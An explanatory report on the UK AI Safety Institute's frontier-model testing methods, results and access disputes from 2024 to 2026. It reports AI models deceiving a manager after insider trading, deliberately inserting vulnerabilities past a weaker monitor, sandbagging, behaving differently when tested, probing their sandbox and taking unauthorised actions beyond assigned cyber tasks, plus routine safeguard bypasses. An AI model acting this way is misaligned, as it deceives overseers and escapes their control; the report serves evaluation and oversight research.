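# The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 statements on testing frontier AI models

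## What did the institute say in February 2024 that its tests would and would not do?

The UK AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections against misuse. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, a change ministers announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its methods and their limits in "AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations", published on 9 February. It discussed them again on 24 October 2024, after nearly a year of practice, in "Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems".

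Both texts concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, or close to it. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and respond in text. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures a developer adds so that the model refuses or blocks harmful requests.

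### The Bletchley Park summit and the founding of the institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The chair's statement of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the European Union, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration but is not listed. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after deployment. The statement sets no deadline and does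 not require any company to hand over a model.

Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Judging whether the companies later kept their word requires first deciding which of these wordings they had agreed to. Several summit participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, commented in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that such commitments would mean little without more accountability.

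The government launched the institute at the summit. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 and given an initial £100 million. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and sharing information between companies, governments and the public. The case for a state tester was partly that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could check the results, and partly that tests bearing on national security require knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would still depend on the companies for access to their models, and the government could say only that it would seek that access.

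The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. On 5 February, its chair, Hogarth (2024), announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before their developers release them (pre-deployment testing). The February document followed four days later.

### Four techniques and four areas

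The AI Safety Institute gave four examples of its testing techniques. In automated capability assessments, it asks many models sets of safety-relevant questions and compares their answers. The institute called these assessments "broad but shallow", and they provide a baseline in each subject. In red-teaming, experts in a field spend time with a model, trying to elicit dangerous abilities and break its safeguards. They use the automated results to decide where to concentrate.

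Human uplift studies compare what people can do with an AI model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. The comparison matters because a model that explains a harmful procedure adds little danger if a search engine explains it equally well. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task of many steps with limited supervision. Agent evaluations test how far it gets. In October, the institute explained more fully how to design these evaluations.

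It planned to apply these techniques in four areas.

| Area | What the institute set out to measure |
|---|---|
| Misuse | How far a model lowers the barriers for people who want to cause harm, in two fields: chemistry and biology, and cyber-attack |
| Societal impacts | How contact with AI systems affects people, and which tasks they use such systems for at work and in private |
| Autonomous systems | Whether agents acting online can copy themselves, persuade or deceive people, or create AI models more capable than themselves |
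| Safeguards | How well a developer's protective measures withstand attempts to get round them |

The founding paper had listed more risks, including large-scale disinformation, privacy harms and effects on democracy. By February the institute had narrowed its first agenda to risks that it judged significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner with them. A risk's absence from the February list is therefore weak evidence about how serious the institute thought it was.

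The institute also lacked the capacity to test every model that companies released, so it selected models by estimated risk. It used the amount of computation that goes into training and the expected accessibility of the finished model as proxies for risk, since a tester can know both in advance. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and wide access lets more people use those capabilities. The institute included both openly released models and those behind access controls. It published no cut-off for either measure and said it intended to develop more rigorous estimates.

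Compute is the weaker of the two proxies because it leaves out what people add to a model after training. One such addition is scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up a task. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised average success on a public set of programming problems by almost 40% over the strongest model with only a basic scaffold.

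### The disclaimers

The institute said that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments" of how safe a system is, and that it does not aim to declare any system "safe". It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. It described itself as a secondary check and a supplementary layer of oversight, "not a regulator", and companies remain responsible for release decisions. Its results are preliminary and subject to scientific limitations, and it said the field has "virtually no established standards of best practice".

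Most of this was consistent with the founding paper, in which the UK government had already said that evaluations were not pass/fail tests. A clean result means that the testers did not find a dangerous ability with the methods and time they had. A worrying result does not automatically lead to any action. At Bletchley, some participants had suggested "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment, perhaps once it reached a certain level of capability. The February document sets no such gate and no level of capability at which a developer should wait. The institute could give governments and companies an early warning, but they would decide how to respond.

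The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody can manipulate the results. This is reasonable, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model on them, and the score would then measure preparation rather than ability. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions were hard enough or the scoring fair, and it fits poorly with the founding paper's reference to "publicly accountable evaluations". The institute said it would publish only a selection of results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Its first technical results, published in May 2024 in the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, covered five models that the public was already using.

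### The demonstrations on misuse

Much of the February document describes demonstrations given at the Bletchley summit by the institute's staff and outside partners. The institute warned that their purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field. The demonstrations vary considerably in how strong a conclusion they can support.

For cyber-attacks, the institute worked with the security company Trail of Bits, whose experts divided an attack into stages and the stages into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or extracting data. They scored LLMs on each task against expert performance. The institute concluded that there may be a limited number of tasks in which the LLMs of the time could make a novice more capable or faster. It added that this finding rested on the judgement of cyber experts, with no baseline of people working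 without an LLM. That is a serious gap, since uplift is the difference between people with a model and people without one. The exercise can suggest which tasks deserve a proper study, but it cannot measure how much LLMs help.

The institute also compared LLMs with web search, with similarly mixed results. In many cases, the two gave users broadly the same information, though LLMs were sometimes faster. In some uses, LLMs could also coach users and troubleshoot, which search does not do. The institute noted that LLMs were also frequently wrong and might leave a novice worse off. It gave no numbers for these findings.

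The evidence on safeguards was more direct, because a single successful bypass proves that they can fail. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that users with basic prompting techniques broke an LLM's safeguards immediately and obtained help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The tests did not show how often safeguards failed across models. Safeguards have since improved unevenly. The AI Security Institute later reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, and still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

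In the best-known result, the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of LLMs from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Because the questions stayed the same, this is reasonable evidence that models quickly got better at answering questions of that kind. But the institute gave no human score for comparison, so readers could not tell whether 60% was the level of a student or a specialist. It later provided a human baseline with a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38%. By 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%.

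Question scores still do not measure what a person can do with the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the kind of uplift study that the February document describes. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs during eight weeks in a real laboratory. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. So few people finished that the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The institute's own work found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared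 with people using only the internet, but writing a protocol is different from carrying it out.

### The demonstrations on bias

The institute first repeated a study by Bianchi and colleagues, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), using the same prompts on a wider range of newer image models. The newer models produced better-quality pictures but still showed demographic stereotypes.

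Its own experiment was on career advice. The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities, varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupation, and had an LLM play a friend who recommends a career. The results for a teenager interested in French and History were as follows.

| Recommended career | Affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
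| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

The teenager's interests stayed the same, so the difference is good evidence that the information about the parents changed the advice. But the institute offered this only as an example, with one profile and one model, and nobody checked whether real teenagers acted on such advice.

Later work suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how much other information the model receives. For *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues collected 243,000 responses from six newer models acting as school counsellors. On a four-point scale, the average shift due to a student's social class was 0.31 when the model received only a label such as "low-income", and 0.08 when it also received average grades and attendance figures. The institute's profiles,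 which included interests and hobbies, may have left the model a lot to infer.

The UK government narrowed this work when it renamed the institute in 2025, saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute's December 2025 report still covers political persuasion and emotional reliance on AI. Meyer (2025) therefore overstated the change in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, which reported that the institute would no longer watch societal risks at all.

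### The demonstrations on autonomous agents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, supplied a demonstration of phishing, a scam that tricks people into revealing private information. An agent was asked to steal a student volunteer's login details. It made a plan, researched the student accurately in one instance and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. The institute concluded that such agents could plan and act but regularly got stuck.

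Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a less flattering account of a similar run in METR's published report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The agent researched the wrong person, someone who shared the target's name. The model refused to continue ten times, and human overseers rewrote the refusals so that the run could go on. The four agents in the study completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, but the researchers warned that these results put no upper limit on the risk from a model, since further training or better software around it could produce a more capable agent.

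Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The stronger model wrote code and deliberately inserted vulnerabilities. The weaker model looked for them and missed them around half of the time. The institute called this a simple proof of concept, and the figure comes from one pairing of models in an artificial setting. The test still shows that adding an AI supervisor is not enough by itself to make a system safe.

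Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, built a simulated company in which an LLM managed a share portfolio. The model had information that insider trading is illegal. Supposed colleagues then messaged it that the company risked bankruptcy and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. It bought the shares 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked about the inside information. The institute cautioned that this single example supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour would be in real use.

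The experiment shows that a model can break a rule and conceal it without any instruction to lie. Whether the model had a deceptive aim of its own is a separate question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the prompt supplied both the role and the objective, and that changing the instructions substantially altered how often the model made the trade. On that reading, the 70% figure applies only to one model under one script. The objection matters less for the practical risk, because an agent can do damage wherever its aims came from. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task.

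## How did the institute say in October 2024 that a model should be tested?

In its October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute explained how it builds a test, starting from the harm the test concerns. It presented the post as its thinking to date rather than as firm recommendations. Some of the steps it described were goals it had not yet reached.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

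Testing begins with risk modelling, or mapping the steps by which a model's ability could lead to real damage. For instance, skill at writing code matters because it might help someone attack critical infrastructure. AISI argued that nobody can assess risk from test results without this step. Risk modelling is difficult because the same ability often has harmless and harmful uses, and because much of the danger depends on circumstances outside the model. It may also require secret information about attackers.

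The path to harm then determines the tests. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should reflect that person's limited knowledge, and testers can take prompts from recordings of such people using AI systems. The tests should also cover the whole path. The institute had found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the others. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, testers use a safer substitute task and need evidence from experts that it is a good substitute.

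The next step is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger specified precautions. One example is the point at which a model removes a barrier that currently stops malicious people. The institute wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it. Otherwise, someone could see a model's score and then set the cutoff just above it.

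At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting thresholds. But by October the institute had only begun to identify them, and the post contains none. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute described assessing models' chemistry and biology abilities against "labs' own risk thresholds", which suggests that developers were still setting at least some of the thresholds.

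### Preregistration

The institute often tests a model shortly before its release, which leaves little time to check the work. It therefore designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the report of results, before it starts setting up the model. The institute compared this to preregistration, the practice of recording a study's plan before collecting the data. The plan covers the risk model, the tasks, the baselines, the scoring and the general form of the headline claims. It also includes guidelines for drawing out the model's abilities, but leaves the final prompts and settings open because testers can tune those only once they have access to the model.

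A written plan makes it harder to change the scoring after an inconvenient result. The institute described a plan that its own research directors and external advisers would review. This review improves quality control, but it does not let the public compare the finished study with the plan, as people can in medicine, where researchers enter their plans in public registers.

### Baselines, elicitation and scoring

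A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. AISI called baselines "essential" and said that it develops them for all its tests, using either people or other leading models. Whether those people should be experts or novices depends on the risk model. The result also depends on how much time they have, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard, since a model can look impressive against people who make little effort. This use of baselines was a clear advance on February, when the institute presented cyber findings without a comparison group and microbiology scores without a human score.

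Testers must also get the model to show the most it can do, which is called capability elicitation. The institute listed five ways to do this. Testers can reword the prompts or adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. They can fine-tune the model by training it further on similar tasks. They can also get round its safeguards or build scaffolding that gives it tools. The effort should match the threat, so concern about well-funded attackers justifies more specialised work. The institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a motivated attacker could achieve.

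Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, they may find wording that works only on those tasks. The institute keeps one set of tasks for tuning and another for scoring, which machine-learning researchers call a dev/test split.

Some tasks are easy to score automatically. In a "capture the flag" challenge, an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, and it either finds the text or does not. Open-ended questions give a fuller picture of what a model knows but are harder to mark. Experts mark the answers, or an LLM marks them using a rubric written by experts. The institute calibrates this automatic grader against scores from human experts.

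AISI also wanted tests to show how close a model is to a threshold it has not yet crossed. A task that every model fails gives no warning until one succeeds. The institute proposed giving partial credit for incomplete solutions, or splitting a hard task into milestones, so that testers can see progress.

### The three tiers

The institute could not run its slowest tests on every model in every area. It was piloting a system in which the results of quick tests determine whether slower ones are necessary.

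| Tier | What the testers do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | To identify possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tuning by hand, new attacks on safeguards, close study of particular successes and failures, some expert red-teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability over earlier models | 1 to 2 weeks |
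| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study | When there is a significant jump in ability, or a concerning result in the standard tier | Several weeks |

Red-teaming takes two forms. In one, experts follow the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, and see how much the model helps with each. In the other, they start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. Both give detailed insight, but the work is expensive and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

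Suppose, for example, that the institute is concerned about novices breaking into company networks, and a new model solves 60% of the institute's automated hacking challenges. The best earlier model solved 35%, so the increase triggers the standard tier. In that tier, testers give the model better tools and find that it can now link several stages of an attack. This finding triggers the elevated tier, in which security experts examine the model at length and the institute compares novices who have the model with novices who have only web search.

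The light tier takes 1 to 2 weeks and the standard tier takes another 1 to 2. If "several weeks" means three to six, the total is five to ten weeks. It could be higher, because the institute explicitly included quality checks and reporting only in its estimate for the light tier. The institute could save some days by starting the standard tier as soon as the automated tests finish, but for a full investigation it would still need access to the model more than a month before release.

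Test results also go out of date. AISI said that a more sophisticated approach would be to test a model repeatedly, starting during training if the model surpassed the best existing ones. Testers would test it again after a major update, such as the addition of web search, and after outside researchers found new ways to draw out abilities or defeat safeguards.

### The results of May 2024

The institute had already used parts of this method in tests of five LLMs, which it described in its first technical blog post, published on 20 May 2024. According to its *Fourth progress report*, it ran the tests that April. The institute called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow to conceal their identities.

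| Area | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public challenges for university students and 10 private challenges | The best models solved more than half of the high-school set but struggled with the university set |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Most models performed about as well as human experts |
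| Agents | Software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, and others that can take from four to 20 hours | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests from a public set and a private set | Simple methods overcame the safeguards of every model in the published results |

The models did about as well on the private hacking challenges as on the public ones. This suggests that they had not simply learned the public solutions in training, though ten private challenges are a weak check. For chemistry and biology, the institute recruited experts with PhDs or relevant work experience and gave them web search and up to an hour for each question. The comparison group was small. For example, only two experts answered each basic biology question.

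The automatic grader was good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and marked as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that human graders had judged incorrect. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the grader and the humans scored 0.52, while the humans scored 0.8 with each other. Unreliable grading of partly correct answers is a problem for the October method, which relies on partial credit for early warning. The institute said it had since improved the grader.

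The researchers also checked their elicitation by running their scaffolding on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants. It scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best published system. In the safeguards tests, they tuned each method on one group of questions and measured its performance on another, as the October post recommends.

However, the May results included no capability thresholds, so readers could learn how the models compared with experts but not how close the models were to a dangerous level. The institute also acknowledged that challenges designed to teach students might not cover the most relevant parts of cyber security.

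In October, AISI referred to its published results for "4 large language models", but the May page refers to five and shows chemistry and biology results for all five, so five is the correct number. The later figure may come from the safeguards results, which cover only four of the models, but AISI did not explain it in either text.

### Open software and private questions

By May 2024 the institute had also released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests. Inspect manages prompts and longer conversations, provides scaffolding for agents and lets one model grade another. Its open-source licence lets other researchers read the code and build their own tests with it.

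The institute still kept its own questions and many of its procedures private, so outside researchers could run the same software but not repeat the institute's most sensitive tests. In October, it said it needed to work out how much to tell companies so that they could trust its results without seeing the full method.

### Can a light test replace a deep one?

In October, the institute did not settle how far results from one tier could replace results from a higher tier. This matters because if a light test misses a danger, the investigation may end there. Later work suggests that light tests are useful for noticing change but cannot replace deeper ones.

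Cyber security provides the best evidence. MLex (2025) reported that the institute published its first trends report on 18 December 2025, after testing more than 30 models. The AI Security Institute found that the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, and that one had begun to complete expert-level tasks. Models did worse in a cyber range, a simulated network where a model must carry out a long attack. They increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages, but rarely the other two.

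The institute saw the same gap at a higher level in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

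The two scores differ because the chance of failure adds up over many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 96% of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 32 steps in about 27% of attempts. This calculation is simplified, because in a real attack one failure can affect later steps and the model can often try again. A test of separate skills does not measure how well a model recovers from mistakes over a long task.

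In biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory from models that do very well on written questions. The AI Security Institute has tried to connect written and laboratory evidence by scoring AI-written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, then checking selected protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the scores predicted what would work. The October post called for this sort of validation, though the institute checked only some of the protocols.

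Deep tests also have limits. The Last Ones range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run.

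GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautioned that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The result also shows why tests need partial credit. AISI reported that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved the range, so counting only full passes would have shown a jump from zero to 12 out of 12, with no measure of progress in between.

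### How close does elicitation come to a model's ceiling?

The institute's scores are best read as a minimum. In one experiment for the December 2025 report, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a single model, which raised the model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as much text processing. The October post allows at most two weeks for the whole standard tier, so a team working to that schedule could easily miss a gain of this size.

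The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The report's main text gives the improvement on the "development set", while a caption describes tuning on a separate set of tasks. If the researchers tuned and scored on the same tasks, part of the gain would come from overfitting to those tasks, which the split between development and test sets is meant to prevent.

The institute acknowledged that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them as much computation as they could use, and does not always build scaffolding for each one. In 2024, it stopped its longest agent tasks at 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In the cyber ranges of April 2026, it allowed 100 million. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

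Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts a month later. It also completed a second range that the April version had failed. Because the model had changed, this is weak evidence that the first test missed something, but it shows how quickly a result can become outdated.

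The institute's forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute shortened that estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

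### Might models fail tests on purpose?

In October 2024, AISI treated sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere, as a future concern. By December 2025, the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but it had no evidence of them doing so unprompted. It used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

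That search could catch only a model that wrote down its intention. The institute also tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but their accuracy fell when a larger model had to carry out a complex task with tools. Monitors that read a model's output also became less accurate. This may be because models make more honest mistakes on harder tasks, and monitors can confuse these with deliberate ones.

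Detection has probably become more difficult since then. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were being evaluated. A behavioural test cannot distinguish between these explanations if the models can recognise it as a test.

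In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), were similarly cautious about safety methods as a whole. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain". Their overall judgement did not depend on any model having crossed a threshold of the kind the institute had set out to define in 2024.

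## What did the institute need from AI companies, and did it get it?

The testing method in the institute's October 2024 post works only if developers cooperate. Testers cannot find the limits of what a model can do if a company gives them only the finished product a few days before launch. The institute therefore used the same post to list what it needed from companies, but it could not require them to provide it because they took part voluntarily.

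### What the institute asked for

AISI wanted both the version of each model that the company planned to release, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a "helpful-only" version without that training. If the release version refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers cannot tell whether it is able to. Testing the helpful-only version shows what an attacker could obtain by getting round the refusals, and comparing the two versions shows how much protection the refusals provide.

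Some of a system's safeguards are filters outside the model that check what users type and what the model writes back. AISI wanted to be able to switch such safeguards off and on. Switching them off lets testers measure the model's abilities without first spending days breaking through, and switching them back on lets testers see which attacks the safeguards stop.

The institute also asked for access to a fine-tuning API, an interface for training a model further. Fine-tuning was one of its methods for drawing out a model's capabilities. If a company sells fine-tuning to its customers, malicious people may be able to buy it too.

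The institute wanted regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who knew the model best. Those staff can explain which prompts and tools suit a new model, and which safeguards the company intends to add. They also have the company's own test results. If the model scores far lower on a similar test run by the institute, the institute's testers have probably missed something.

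Testers also needed enough time to run the tests, check the results and report back before release, while the company could still act on them. By the institute's estimates, completing all three tiers of testing takes more than a month.

Finally, AISI wanted to protect its tests, for example through guarantees that companies would not log them. A company that kept the prompts could train a later model on them, even by accident. The prompts might also reveal what the government knows about a weapon or an attacker. For similar reasons, AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touched on national security.

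### Proxy models

AISI was considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version of a model similar enough to the one the company would release. The slow parts of testing could then start sooner.

Tests on a proxy can miss changes made to a model before its release. Further training can add abilities, and the developer may still be adjusting the safeguards. Even a month's changes can matter, as the institute found when it retested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. AISI acknowledged that nobody had precisely defined "similar" or settled how to validate results from a proxy. Testers could repeat some tests on the final model, but that would use some of the time saved.

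### The security it offered

Companies had reasons to be careful, because the institute would hold commercial secrets about unreleased products, as well as methods for removing safeguards. The institute also noted that its own work might produce a more dangerous system than the one it received.

In return for access, the institute promised strict security. It divided its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gave people only the information they needed. It used code names for each main AI company and each pre-deployment test, so that a leaked message would reveal less. It also ran regular penetration tests, in which security specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

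These measures mostly guard against leaks and outside attackers, but the models under test later became a risk too. In April 2026, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent confined to a sandbox on the institute's research platform identified the organisation by name, despite countermeasures the institute had already taken. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

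A more serious failure followed in July. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Letting the institute disable safeguards makes its tests more informative but also makes a containment failure more dangerous.

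### The dispute of April 2024

In early 2024, the press reported that companies were asking how long the institute's tests would take and what they would cover. Those details mattered to companies with launch dates, and the institute had not yet published its estimates for the tiers.

In April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not sharing their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind, based in London, had given the institute early access. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without first giving the institute time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

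Four people close to the matter told Politico that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the institute access to the new models they were about to release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the US AI Safety Institute. Britain and the US had partly addressed that complaint on 1 April, when they signed an agreement for their institutes to test models jointly and share access to them.

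Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on what they agreed to around the Bletchley summit. The summit's testing statement only "recognised the importance" of working together, but Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that the UK had secured a firmer commitment beforehand from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to provide their latest models before release. By that account, OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen short, but Meta had made no such commitment. In May 2024, UK AISI wrote only that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which a company could do after releasing a model.

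A participant in an online discussion wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the Politico report very wrong and said that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. They supposedly could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves less weight than the Politico report, which had four sources, although they were anonymous too. For Anthropic, at least, Clark's comment fits the report better than it fits the denial.

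### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's position soon changed. The institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The institute and its American counterpart then tested an upgraded version before its release on 22 October, and the results appeared on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two bodies had never before shared results from parallel pre-deployment tests.

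Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and findings. They covered biology, cyber-attack, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, they used the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these main scores:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
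|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% |

In cyber security, the US institute found the new model slightly behind the best comparison model, while the UK institute found it ahead. The UK institute used a larger set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned in their technical report that they had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which could create arbitrary differences between models. Some of the smaller gaps may also fall within the margin of error.

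Both institutes got round the safeguards they tested, and the UK institute did so "routinely". Only the US institute published findings on biology. The UK institute gave no reason for withholding its own, though the February document had warned that national security would restrict what it published.

The exercise met part of the time condition, since Anthropic received the findings before release. But the institutes described their access only as "limited", and their overview does not give the number of days or mention a helpful-only model. They wrote in their technical report that more time and resources would support firmer conclusions, and that users would probably find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and bypass its safeguards. They tested a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated one might produce different results, which is also a problem with proxies.

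The institutes published a similar joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

### Deeper access in 2025

By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were describing much closer cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how work on safeguards against biological misuse began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US counterpart.) The UK institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again.

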